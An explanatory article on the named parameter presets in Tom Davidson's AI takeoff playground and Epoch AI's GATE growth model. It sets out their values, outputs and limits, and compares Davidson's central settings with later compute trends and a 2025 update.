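# Aggressive, central and conservative parameter presets in AI takeoff and growth models

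## What is a parameter preset, and what do the models behind it calculate?

A parameter preset is a named set of values for all of a model's inputs, which a user can load with one click. Two interactive models of AI progress came with presets. One is the takeoff playground, which the research group Epoch AI built in 2023 around a model by Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It is part of the website for Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The other is the simulator that Epoch AI describes in *GATE* (2025). GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates AI automation and the world economy together.

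The playground shows projected curves for hardware, software and the largest AI training run. Loading the "aggressive" preset steepens the curves and brings forward the year in which AI could do every cognitive task, while loading "conservative" pushes that year back. When the blogger at Astral Codex Ten switched from "best guess" to "conservative", the date changed and the sudden acceleration of hardware and software progress disappeared. That acceleration had remained through most changes to single inputs.

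Presets exist because these models have many parameters, which are numbers the user sets before a run. One blogger counted sixteen main parameters in Davidson's model plus fifty additional ones, and few users have an opinion on all sixty-six. The central preset fills them with middle values and is labelled "best guess", "default" or "median", depending on the tool. An aggressive preset consists mostly of values that make AI progress faster than in the central preset, and a conservative preset mostly of values that make it slower. Running the model once under each preset and comparing the results is called a preset sweep.

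### Where the models come from

Both tools descend from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy (Bio Anchors). Davidson's post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes the report's three components: a probability distribution over the computation needed to train a human-level AI, steady improvement in algorithms that reduces the computation needed, and steady growth in the size of training runs. The main changes in his 2023 model are that algorithms and hardware improve in response to research spending, and that AI that cannot yet do everything already does part of the research. With the same distribution over training needs and faster growth in spending, his median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. GATE followed in 2025 and put a similar mechanism inside a standard model of economic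 growth. Its central estimate of training needs comes from Cotra and some of its estimates of research productivity come from Davidson, so agreement between the two tools is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

### The loop

Both models are built around a cycle, and both are compute-centric, meaning that in them computation, adjusted for the quality of algorithms, determines what AI can do.

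1. Spending buys chips and pays for research into better chips and better algorithms.
2. More chips, cheaper chips and better algorithms allow a larger effective training run.
3. A larger run yields AI that can do a larger share of the tasks people do.
4. Automated tasks raise economic output and speed up research, which leaves more to spend and makes each round of improvement come sooner.

The quantity that passes from step to step is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. If the algorithms of 2025 get ten times as much out of each operation as those of 2020 did, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 counts as 10^26 in 2020 terms. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy writes the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

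effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

The effect of step 4 depends on the share of tasks AI automates and on how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People then move to the other half, which puts twice as many workers on each task, and if AI at least keeps pace on its own half, output at least doubles. More generally, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x). The gain can be larger because AI may soon do far more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks that still need humans limit it. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, the maximum is 1/(1−x)^3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between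 4 and 64. These figures come from his simplified version. The full model also includes tasks that only machines and equipment can do, which lowers the maximum. He applies the same logic to research, where the short-run gain is a faster pace of discovery.

The models determine the spending in step 1 differently. In Davidson's model, investment grows at roughly its current rate until AI can automate a few per cent of tasks. The world then "wakes up", and investment grows at a faster rate that the user also sets. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky". In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses the investment path that gives a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The user sets inputs such as the household's patience, and the model calculates investment from them.

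### Distances and speeds

The numbers in these models are so large that users count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, or about 2.5 OOMs larger.

The training requirement is the effective compute needed, in a given model, to train an AI that can do all the tasks the model covers. Davidson's model covers cognitive tasks, and its central value is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. GATE covers every economically useful task, and its default is 10^36.5 FLOP. The FLOP gap is the distance between the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks and the full training requirement. Davidson's central value for the 20% level is 10^32 FLOP, so the gap is 4 OOMs, or a factor of 10,000. GATE expresses the gap as a fraction of the distance between today's largest training run and the training requirement. The default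 in its Epoch AI documentation is 55% of about 11 OOMs, or roughly 6 OOMs.

Takeoff duration is the time it takes to get from the 20% line to the 100% line. It is roughly the effective compute gap between the two lines divided by the yearly growth in effective compute. In Davidson's toy calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution, effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, so a gap of 4 OOMs takes eight years to cross. His full model, again without that contribution, gives about twelve years because it includes more bottlenecks. When he lets AI help with research and production, takeoff takes about five years.

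Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020, and it distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that can automate it. Automating a task also requires enough chips to run the copies needed to replace every human worker on it. This distinction changes his results by less than a year. More importantly, the measure tracks what AI could readily do, meaning profitably and within a year of an organisation making it a priority, rather than what firms have actually handed over to it. Davidson expects actual deployment to take closer to ten years than three, if AI does what people want of it. He also chose the 20% starting point himself and admits it is fairly arbitrary. A few lucky successes such as automated driving could carry AI past 5%, and by 50% the world may already look very different.

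Research returns measure how many times hardware or software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. From past data, Davidson estimates about 5 doublings for hardware and 1.25 for software. If cumulative spending on software research grows by 25% a year, software efficiency then grows by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31% a year, and doubles every 2.2 years. Hardware looks four times as responsive, but growth in cumulative spending responds slowly to changes in annual spending. If growth in annual spending on hardware research jumps from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10%.

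GATE has an equation for the same idea. Leaving aside the physical limits that eventually stop progress, efficiency E grows at the rate

g = θ · E^(−φ) · I^λ

where I is research spending and θ is a constant that fits the equation to current growth. The exponent φ captures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and λ how far extra spending turns into extra progress. For g to stay constant, the fall in E^(−φ) has to cancel the rise in I^λ, and that happens when E grows λ/φ times as fast as I. This ratio is the research return. Epoch AI's defaults are 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. A value of 1 is the dividing line in its documentation: returns that stay above 1 produce growth that keeps accelerating, and returns below 1 produce progress that slows down.

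"Aggressive" is ambiguous for the FLOP gap. If the training requirement stays at 10^36 and the gap shrinks from 4 OOMs to 2, takeoff starts at 10^34 instead of 10^32, so it is shorter once it begins. But the world then has to get from 10^32 to 10^34 with much less help from AI, so full automation arrives later. Davidson notes in a footnote that values that are aggressive for takeoff speed are sometimes conservative for dates.

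### Runs by the thousand

Nobody knows the right value for any of the important parameters, so Davidson and Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times in a Monte Carlo analysis, drawing the parameter values at random from probability distributions each time. For nearly every parameter, half the draws fall between the conservative and central values and half between the central and aggressive values, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each half. No draw can fall outside the conservative and aggressive values. The exception is the training requirement, which is drawn from an adjusted version of Cotra's distribution.

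The results are a spread of outcomes, reported as percentiles. The 10th percentile is the value that 10% of runs fall below, and the median is the 50th percentile. Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, the 10th percentile for takeoff duration is 0.8 years, the median is 2.9 years and the 90th percentile is 12.5 years. Epoch AI describes this analysis, rather than the presets, as the part of the website that best summarises which developments are most plausible under the model.

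### What a preset is not

A preset run is not necessarily its author's forecast. Davidson's central preset gives a takeoff of about five years, but his own median is three. He got his personal numbers by starting from the Monte Carlo results and adjusting them by eye for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the model leaves out. Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as "conditional forecasts" of what would follow if the assumptions held, and does not present them as its own predictions.

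A preset run isn't a percentile of a forecast either. Davidson's central preset gives a takeoff of five years, while the median of his Monte Carlo runs is 2.9. One reason is that a low training requirement rules out a wide FLOP gap. Today's AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, so the whole gap has to fit between current training runs and the requirement for full automation. Once Davidson excludes the impossible combinations, the median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3. The Monte Carlo runs also allow for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens takeoff further. The mismatch between presets and percentiles can be larger for aggressive and conservative presets. The GATE paper mentions bundles of 5th or 95th percentile values for the parameters, but the chance that every parameter is as high as its 95th percentile is much lower than one in twenty, unless the parameters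 are all closely correlated.

Planners use "scenario" to mean a coherent story in which particular actors have reasons for what they do and one development leads to the next. A preset contains no such story, although the GATE paper writes of "bundles of parameters or scenarios" as if the two were the same, and Davidson calls his central run the "best-guess scenario". A preset might combine fast growth in chip spending with high research returns, with no explanation of why the two should go together. Davidson did consider which values belong together (he expects hardware spending to take off if spending on software research does), but he put those links into the random draws of the Monte Carlo analysis.

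Loading a preset is a poor sensitivity test because it changes every parameter at once, which hides how much each one matters. The simplest kind of sensitivity test changes one parameter and holds the rest fixed. Davidson did this for each parameter, moving it from its conservative to its aggressive value, and concluded that the training requirement matters most for takeoff speed, followed by the FLOP gap. The blogger who lost the acceleration under the "conservative" preset couldn't tell which parameter had caused the change. He suspected the penalty for running research in parallel and the bottleneck from tasks AI can't do, so he set both back to their normal values by hand. The acceleration did not return, and he never found out which of the other parameters was responsible.

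### Doubt about values and doubt about equations

Draws, percentiles and sensitivity tests deal with parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about the values to put into a given model. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right variables and equations. The *GATE* paper makes this distinction at the start of its limitations section and concedes that trying plausible ranges of values can't fully make up for structural simplifications.

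One such simplification is effective compute. A new technique might reduce the computation AI needs for tasks it can already do, or it might let AI do new tasks while saving very little computation on the old ones. GATE measures both as progress on the same scale, and no parameter value can separate them. Davidson's model has a similar limitation, since it assumes that capabilities improve smoothly as inputs grow. He puts the probability of a large jump around the human level at about 6%, but no setting of the model produces one, so he had to add that possibility to his results by hand.

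A preset can only express uncertainty about parameter values. It may cover less of that uncertainty than its label suggests, because the aggressive preset shifts most parameters toward faster progress and the conservative preset shifts most toward slower progress. This leaves open whether the presets span the uncertainty about AI progress or mostly change the pace of one scenario.

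## What do the presets of the 2023 takeoff playground change, and what comes out?

Davidson developed the model behind the playground, the Full Takeoff Model, for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Users can look up his reasons for his preferred values in the playground. Epoch AI's site also has four finished reports: two Monte Carlo analyses, a test of how much each parameter matters, and a comparison of several scenarios.

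The presets are called "Best Guess", "Aggressive" and "Conservative", and the last two labels refer to takeoff speed rather than to dates. His summary for Open Philanthropy explains the main "Best Guess" values in detail. For the other two presets, it gives only the direction in which the values differ from those, and the numbers are in a separate list.

### What the presets set

The model is built around three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the site, one covers goods and services, one hardware research and one software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity factor. The parameters in the table control how fast these inputs grow, how well one can replace another, and how much progress they produce.

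| Parameter | Central value | Aggressive direction |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | lower |
| FLOP gap | 4 OOMs | narrower |
| Hardware research returns | about 5 | higher |
| Software research returns | 1.25 | higher |
| Parallelisation penalty | 0.7 | closer to 1 |
| Growth in world spending on AI compute after wake-up | about 22% a year | faster |
| Growth in the largest run's share of that compute after wake-up | 72% a year, up to a cap of about 10% | faster |
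| Growth in hardware research spending after wake-up | 17% a year | faster |
| Growth in software research labour after wake-up | 25% a year | faster |
| Substitutability between tasks (ρ) | −0.5 | closer to 0 |
| Ceilings on spending | 1% of world GDP for the largest run, 1% for hardware research | higher |

In the central preset, investment speeds up at "wake-up", when AI can automate 6% of tasks, although a footnote in Davidson's summary gives 3%. Before wake-up, spending on hardware research grows at about 4% a year and software research labour at about 20%. The 72% in the table is a continuous growth rate, equivalent to roughly doubling every year. Davidson also describes it as "~3X per year", but 72% fits his totals better.

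Substitutability needs some algebra. Suppose AI takes over a share x of tasks and produces an amount a on each of them, while people crowd onto the remaining tasks and produce h on each. Total output is then

output = [x · a^ρ + (1−x) · h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If people produced 1 per task before automation, they produce h = 1/(1−x) per task once a fraction x of tasks is automated. When ρ is negative, a^ρ shrinks toward zero as AI output grows, so even unlimited AI can raise output only to 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so automating half of all tasks raises output at most eightfold. The limit would be fourfold at ρ = −1 and 32-fold at ρ = −0.25. Modest changes in ρ, a parameter few users have an opinion on, therefore greatly change how much a half-automated economy can produce.

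The supply of capital, such as machines and equipment, is another limit. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI without extra capital would raise GDP about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. A footnote in his full *Takeoff speeds report* gives fourfold for GDP. In software research, computing power for experiments is the equivalent of capital.

The model also limits how efficient chips and algorithms can ever become, and research returns worsen as efficiency approaches those limits. The spending ceilings matter less in the central run, because training runs usually meet the requirement for full automation before they cost 1% of world GDP. The cap on the largest training run's share of the world's compute matters sooner. Once a training run uses about 10% of all AI compute, its growth depends on better chips, better algorithms and more total spending.

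Some assumptions are built into the equations and stay the same in every preset. In the model, firms deploy new AI systems without delay, and workers whose tasks disappear move to other tasks immediately. Capabilities improve continuously with inputs, which do not include training data.

### Where the values come from

Davidson based the training requirement on Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Her median for transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, was 10^35 FLOP. He raised this by one order of magnitude because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build than transformative AI.

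The evidence for the FLOP gap is weaker, and Davidson considers anything from about 1 to about 8 OOMs plausible. The largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and he thought that even a run 300 times larger, or about 10^27 FLOP, would fall short of the 20% line. With a training requirement of 10^36 FLOP, the gap can therefore be at most about 9 OOMs.

Within that bound, Davidson's evidence gives different estimates of the gap. He guesses that two more improvements the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would be enough to cross it, or about 5 OOMs. Extrapolations of language-model test scores gave a similar answer, with models passing some tests about 4 OOMs of training compute earlier than others. Brain size suggests a much smaller gap. In people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. If that relationship held at larger sizes, a brain ten times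 larger would add about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so this argument gives 2 OOMs. He calls the extrapolation heroic, and it ignores that AI can be very good at some tasks long before it is passable at others.

Automating part of a job often means reorganising the whole job, so AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may have to be nearly as capable as AI that can do all of them, which would make the gap small. But differences in horizon length could make it large. Bio Anchors uses this term for the amount of work a model has to do before it gets useful feedback in training. If feedback after ten seconds is enough to learn 20% of tasks but the hardest tasks need a month, training on the hardest tasks takes more than 5 OOMs more compute.

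To estimate how fast spending could grow after wake-up, Davidson looked for industries that had met sudden, very large demand. For purchases of computing power, he used recent semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and wartime munitions production. For hardware research, he used American defence and space research after the Second World War. These are reasonable comparisons for how fast an industry can expand, but they can't show when investors will want it to expand.

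He chose a cautious value for software progress, one of the main inputs to the "best guess" preset. In most measurements of particular fields, algorithmic efficiency doubled every one to two years, but he followed Bio Anchors in assuming that algorithms for training general AI had improved more slowly, doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years and also shorten takeoff.

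Davidson does not attach probabilities to the outer presets. The closest he comes to explaining what they represent is at the end of his summary, where he argues for both a fast and a slow takeoff. His strongest argument for a fast takeoff combines a gap of about 1 OOM with a rapid rise in investment, which has plenty of room to grow because AI spending started so small. He adds that progress might come in jumps, and that a simpler model, which places AI capability on a single scale, predicts a takeoff of only half a year to two years. His strongest argument for a slow takeoff combines a wide gap, a high training requirement, slow growth in investment and data shortages, which the model leaves out. He also cites chess, Go and draughts, where programs took decades to go from amateur to champion level.

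### What comes out

Published results for the presets come from different versions of the model. Some sources give only the date of full automation, so the next table marks missing figures with a dash. The last two rows show runs in which Davidson changed only the training requirement and the FLOP gap; these are not presets.

| Run | AI could do 20% of tasks | AI could do 100% | Takeoff duration |
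|---|---|---|---|
| Best Guess, Davidson's summary | about 2039 | 2044 | about 5 years |
| Best Guess, later playground figures | 2036 | about 2040 | about 4 years |
| Aggressive, parallelisation penalty 0.7 | – | 2027 | – |
| Requirement 10^33, gap 3 OOMs | – | 2038 | – |
| Requirement 10^39, gap 6 OOMs | – | 2050 | – |

The 2027 date comes from Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's report and ran the Aggressive and Best Guess presets with the same parallelisation penalty. He got 2027 for Aggressive and 2040 for Best Guess, and gives no date for Conservative. Because the simulation starts in 2022, takeoff in the Aggressive run can't last longer than about five years.

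The two dates for Best Guess probably differ because the 2044 figure leaves out a trade-off between training and thinking time. An AI system often does better if it can try many answers and pick the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Under Davidson's central values, by the time anyone could train a human-level AI, there would be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it. Some of that power could let a weaker model think for longer, which he estimates would reduce the size of the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. Including this trade-off brings the central date forward by about five years, to roughly the date in the later playground figures.

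In Davidson's two extra runs, changing the training requirement by a factor of a thousand moves the date of full automation by only six years in either direction. This is partly because he widened the gap as he raised the requirement, so useful AI still arrived fairly early and helped with the remaining progress. The Aggressive preset brings full automation forward by 13 years because it changes many other parameters besides the requirement and the gap.

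### Which parameters matter most

From the tests that vary one parameter at a time, Davidson draws this ranking for takeoff speed:

1. the training requirement
2. the FLOP gap
3. the parallelisation penalty
4. software research returns
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how strongly the tasks AI can't do hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time can replace training

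The training requirement comes first because it limits the FLOP gap and also affects takeoff in other ways. A low requirement means that takeoff starts while the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's AI chips, so developers can grow their runs quickly by using more of the existing chips. Davidson's simple calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution, gives a takeoff of two to three years for a gap of 2 OOMs and eight years for a gap of 4 OOMs.

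The parallelisation penalty measures how much faster research goes when more people work on it at the same time. Ten researchers working for ten years will usually get further than 100 working for one year, because some work has to wait for earlier results and some gets done twice. If the penalty is an exponent on research effort, as is usual in growth models, ten times the effort gives about five times the progress with a penalty of 0.7, but only 1.26 times with a penalty of 0.1.

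Hardware returns and spending growth are not on the list, even though they take up much of the parameter table, perhaps because they have little effect on the length of takeoff. In a later test, which used a version of the model with updated values, raising the growth rate of semiconductor spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year shortened takeoff by only about four months.

Epoch AI calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial", and the ranking does depend on the values of the other parameters. Kannegieter found that lowering the penalty from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years under Best Guess. The same change had a smaller effect under Aggressive, where everything happens in a few years anyway, and a larger one under Conservative. Davidson's order may therefore not hold under either of those presets.

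### Disputes over the central values

Kannegieter thinks the central dates are too early. His *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, published with Davidson's encouragement, gives five arguments for later ones. He worries about the difficulty of speeding up research by adding researchers, and about the quality of training data, which the model leaves out. Davidson praised the review and replied on the points where he disagreed. Kannegieter then accepted that breakthroughs in synthetic data (training data produced by AI) would help, but he wanted evidence that individual synthetic examples can be true to the real world and that a collection of them can have the right mix.

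The objection about data is serious because no preset includes a data shortage. Davidson lists this omission as a limitation and says it could affect the results in either direction, depending on how quickly data can grow. The objection about parallel research is a weaker argument for much later dates. A penalty of 0.1 makes additional researchers nearly useless but delays full automation by only five years under the central preset.

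Other critics think the central preset is too slow, mostly because of the training requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who gave Davidson feedback on the report, had earlier used a median of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, about 6.5 OOMs below Davidson's value. GPT-4 used roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Before counting better algorithms, that is four OOMs short of full automation on Kokotajlo's estimate and more than ten on Davidson's.

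Davidson acknowledges that his requirement is higher than some other people's. He and Epoch AI therefore repeated the Monte Carlo analysis with a median requirement of about 10^31. The median year of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 or 2034, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

The date depends on more than the compute requirement. In the discussion of *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one participant defended a median of 10^32 FLOP for transformative AI with 2023 algorithms, which he noted is only about 2.3 more jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Another participant compared his forecast with the playground's second Monte Carlo analysis, whose median was just one order of magnitude lower. That analysis gave a 28% chance of full automation before 2030, while the first participant had given transformative AI about a 2% chance.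 Such a small difference in the requirement can hardly explain that disagreement, so most of it must come from different views on how fast spending will grow, how fast algorithms will improve and how much AI will help.

### The central preset against later evidence

Growth in computing power is the easiest part of the central preset to check, since it requires no judgement about what AI can do. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 attempt to update Davidson's model, compares the original settings with trends that Epoch AI has measured since. In the original model, the effective compute of the largest training run grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year before wake-up. According to Epoch AI's figures, the physical compute used in training was growing by a factor of four to five a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing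 about twelvefold a year.

Three years of growth at 2.5 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 16, and three years at twelve times a year by about 1,700. Even after wake-up, when investment is supposed to surge, Davidson's central estimate starts at only 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or about fivefold. The central preset put wake-up around 2034. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, published soon after the report, called that date "way too conservative" and raised the possibility that wake-up had already happened.

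Individual training runs have also grown faster than the original settings imply. By one published estimate, training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 17 times as much as GPT-4 a little over two years earlier. The largest runs therefore grew by a factor of three to four each year. This is slower than Epoch AI's trend, but the original settings imply that physical computation should less than double each year.

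With the faster growth rates and the requirement still at 10^36, the updated model reaches full automation in late 2034 instead of 2040. If the trend lasts, the central preset's growth rates alone made it about six years too slow. The trend may not last, because spending on the largest runs was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the 2025 update estimates that by around 2030 the next generation would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. Its central and conservative scenarios therefore include a slowdown in compute growth, while its aggressive scenario does not.

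The training requirement is much harder to test. It is measured in 2020 FLOP, so Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP has to be adjusted for improvements in algorithms since then. Without that adjustment, Grok 4 is more than nine OOMs short of the central requirement of 10^36. Five years of progress at Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year make its run equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, while Davidson's slower rate gives only about 2 × 10^27. Grok 4 was the largest run with a published estimate in 2025, and even at Epoch AI's rate it was still about seven OOMs short of the central requirement and three short of the 20% line.

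In the central preset, AI that can do 1% of tasks requires about 10^30 FLOP, since Davidson's curve puts it about 2 orders of magnitude below AI that can do 20%. If that is right, Grok 4 could not readily automate even 1% of the economy's cognitive work. Davidson's yardstick for 1% is a potential contribution of about $500 billion a year to world output.

The 2025 update derives its training requirement from what AI systems could already do. It estimates that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that their training runs were equivalent to about 10^27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. It keeps Davidson's distance of 6 OOMs between 1% and 100% automation, of which a little over 5 remain from 2.5%. That puts the requirement for full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four OOMs below his. This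 change alone brings full automation forward from 2040 to 2032, and combining it with the faster growth brings it forward to late 2028.

The best evidence behind the 2.5% comes from a set of research engineering tasks by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. On these tasks, the best models of late 2024 did about as well as human experts when both had roughly four hours, but the experts pulled ahead when they had more time. The update also argues that if AI could do 1% of a researcher's core work, the researcher might pay about $500 a month for it, which seems reasonable to expect.

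The estimate is plausible but uncertain. The update gives a range of 1% to 10% and says the share is hard to determine from data. Four-hour tasks with a clear score are also easier for AI than most research, and AI research is probably easier to automate than the rest of the economy. But the update places systems that can do a few per cent of research tasks at 10^27, while the central preset places the first 1% of tasks in general at 10^30. The difference between research and other work is slight in Davidson's model, so it is unlikely to explain this gap of three orders of magnitude.

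The lower requirement depends as much on the shape of Davidson's curve as on the evidence from 2024. The update's conservative scenario assumes that the late 2024 systems could do 1% of research tasks and that reaching 100% takes another 8 orders of magnitude, which brings the requirement back up to 10^35. So even if we know what AI can do today, we are still quite unsure how much harder the last tasks will be. The conservative scenario also assumes a sharp slowdown in compute and algorithms, and it reaches full automation in the mid-2030s. In the update's aggressive scenario, AI does every task by the end of 2026, which is now less than three months away. The update's scenarios have the same labels as the playground's presets but different values.

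AI systems have become far more capable since late 2024 and their training runs have grown, so a new estimate of the requirement would have to measure both again. If effective compute has kept growing twelvefold a year since Grok 4, the largest runs should pass 10^30 FLOP in 2026 or 2027, depending on whether one counts from the algorithms of 2020 or 2022. They should pass 10^32 a little under two years later. On the central preset, AI would be able to do the first 1% of cognitive tasks at 10^30 FLOP and 20% at 10^32. On the updated requirement, it would be able to do nearly all of them by 10^32.

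## What did the preset bundles in Epoch AI's GATE simulator contain?

Epoch AI published much less about GATE's presets than about those of the 2023 playground. According to the *GATE* paper, users could set each parameter by hand or choose among "pre-specified bundles", such as median values or 5th or 95th percentile values. Neither the paper's account of the simulator nor Epoch AI's web documentation names the bundles or lists their values. Epoch AI did publish a default for nearly every parameter and a range for most of them, usually with its reasons. The bundles' values presumably fell within those ranges, so the ranges are the best guide to their contents.

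If Epoch AI meant its examples literally, a bundle of 95th percentile values would not be an aggressive preset. High research returns speed up AI progress, but a high training requirement and a steep cost of adding chips quickly slow it down. For every parameter to favor faster progress, Epoch AI would have had to use the 95th percentile for some and the 5th for others. The paper doesn't mention this adjustment.

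Other descriptions of the simulator don't give the missing labels. Empiricrafting's *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode in which economists discuss GATE, links to the simulator as the "AI and Automation Scenario Explorer", which is a name for the whole tool. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, asked for "some presets that are closer to our views" and found the website's parameters very different from what he thought likely. Either none of the bundles came close to his views, or the version he tested had no bundles.

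The simulator is probably no longer online. An older version of Epoch AI's documentation describes a playground where readers could change the settings and see the results. The newer version accompanies only the paper and has no playground, although Epoch AI does not mention withdrawing it in either version.

### Three modules and one planner

GATE has three modules, for compute, automation and production. The compute module turns spending on chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute. Better hardware only improves chips bought afterwards, while better software also raises the output of chips already running.

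The automation module divides effective compute between training AI and running it. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025. That share stays constant until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each further order of magnitude of effective compute until it reaches 100% at the training requirement. With the default values, the threshold is about 10^30.6 FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start of the simulation.

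In GATE, up to 5 orders of magnitude of extra runtime compute can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. A training run of 10^34 FLOP can therefore be enough for full automation, although the hardest tasks then need up to 100,000 times as much compute to run as they would after a full-sized training run.

The compute needed to run AI also differs between tasks. Replacing a worker on the easiest task takes 10^15 FLOP a year, a figure Epoch AI took from early programs for recognising printed characters. The hardest task takes 10^24 FLOP a year, about 30 times one estimate of the computation a human brain does in a year.

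The production module adds these AI workers to the human ones and combines their labour with machines, buildings and other capital. The result is world output, which the planner then divides among consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The planner tries to make this sum as large as possible:

V = Σ e^(−(β−n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, n is population growth, β is the rate at which the household discounts the future (5% a year by default), and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. With the default η of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth about 37% as much to a household after its consumption doubles.

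A computer solves this by guessing every decision for every year, then repeatedly adjusting the decisions to raise V. The plan typically covers 160 years, but only the first 80 are reported. Unless the user turns on the optional uncertainty add-on, the planner knows from the first year that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute this will take.

### Defaults and ranges

Epoch AI's documentation lists 35 parameters for the core model. In the team's experience, four matter most: the training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction, and the research returns for hardware and for software. The first two determine what a given amount of effective compute can do, and the research returns determine how expensive it is to get more. The table adds three parameters that affect the supply of effective compute.

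| Parameter | Default | Range | What the range rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's distribution |
| FLOP gap fraction | 55% | 40% to 80% | two what-if cases |
| Hardware research returns | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 | Davidson's estimates from graphics chips, 2006–2022 |
| Software research returns | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 | studies of several kinds of software |
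| Maximum software efficiency, relative to 2025 | 10^4 | 50 to 10^8 in the paper, 100 to 10^12 in the documentation | several rough arguments |
| Initial software progress | 70% a year | doubling every 8 months to every 2 years | benchmark studies, adjusted by judgment |
| Exponent for the cost of adding chips | 4 | 3 to 5 | judgment |

The ranges for research returns come from estimates that Epoch AI cites. For the settings themselves, the paper gives ranges for λ and φ, the two exponents whose ratio, λ/φ, determines the returns. For hardware, λ ranges from 0.0625 to 1 and φ from 0.01 to 1. Choosing them independently would therefore allow returns from about 0.06 to 100, a far wider range than any estimate.

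The last parameter in the table needs an explanation. Chip factories take time to build (Epoch AI cites a sample of 635, which took around two years from construction to production), so a buyer who wants many more chips at once has to pay a large premium. In GATE, the premium multiplies the cost of new chips by

[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a·x)

where x is the number of new chips per year as a share of the existing stock, a is two years by default and χ is the exponent. Adding chips at a rate equal to the whole existing stock makes each one cost ten times as much when χ is 4. With an exponent of 3 the multiple is about 4, and with 5 it is about 24. This parameter alone could therefore make a rapid expansion more than five times as expensive in one bundle as in another.

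GATE defines the gap as a share of the remaining distance, so it avoids the impossible combinations that Davidson had to exclude. The gap also widens automatically when the training requirement rises.

If a fast bundle took the lowest training requirement and the lowest gap fraction, and a slow bundle took the highest of each, the gap would be about 3 OOMs in the fast bundle and 12 in the slow one. AI would start taking over new tasks at about 10^28.8 FLOP in the slow bundle, compared with 10^30.1 in the fast one, but the slow bundle would need a far larger training run for the last tasks.

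### How Epoch AI chose the ranges

The FLOP gap fraction shows how much these numbers depend on judgment. The largest training run at the start is about 11 OOMs below the training requirement. Epoch AI assumed that AI might be able to automate a substantial share of work after another decade of progress, which would add 5 OOMs on the trend it used. That leaves 6 of the 11 OOMs, or 55%.

For the low end, Epoch AI considered the view of several AI researchers that small increases in compute will bring rapid improvements. If 2 OOMs were enough to take AI from an insignificant share of the economy to half of it, 4 would cover the whole economy. That is 4 of the 11 OOMs, or 36%, which Epoch AI rounded to 40%. For the high end, it supposed that AI needs only 2 more OOMs before it begins to automate additional tasks, which leaves 9 of the 11, or 82%, rounded to 80%.

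Neither calculation involves a probability. The low end is what would follow if certain researchers were right, so it can't be used to infer how likely a value below 40% is. Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for this parameter.

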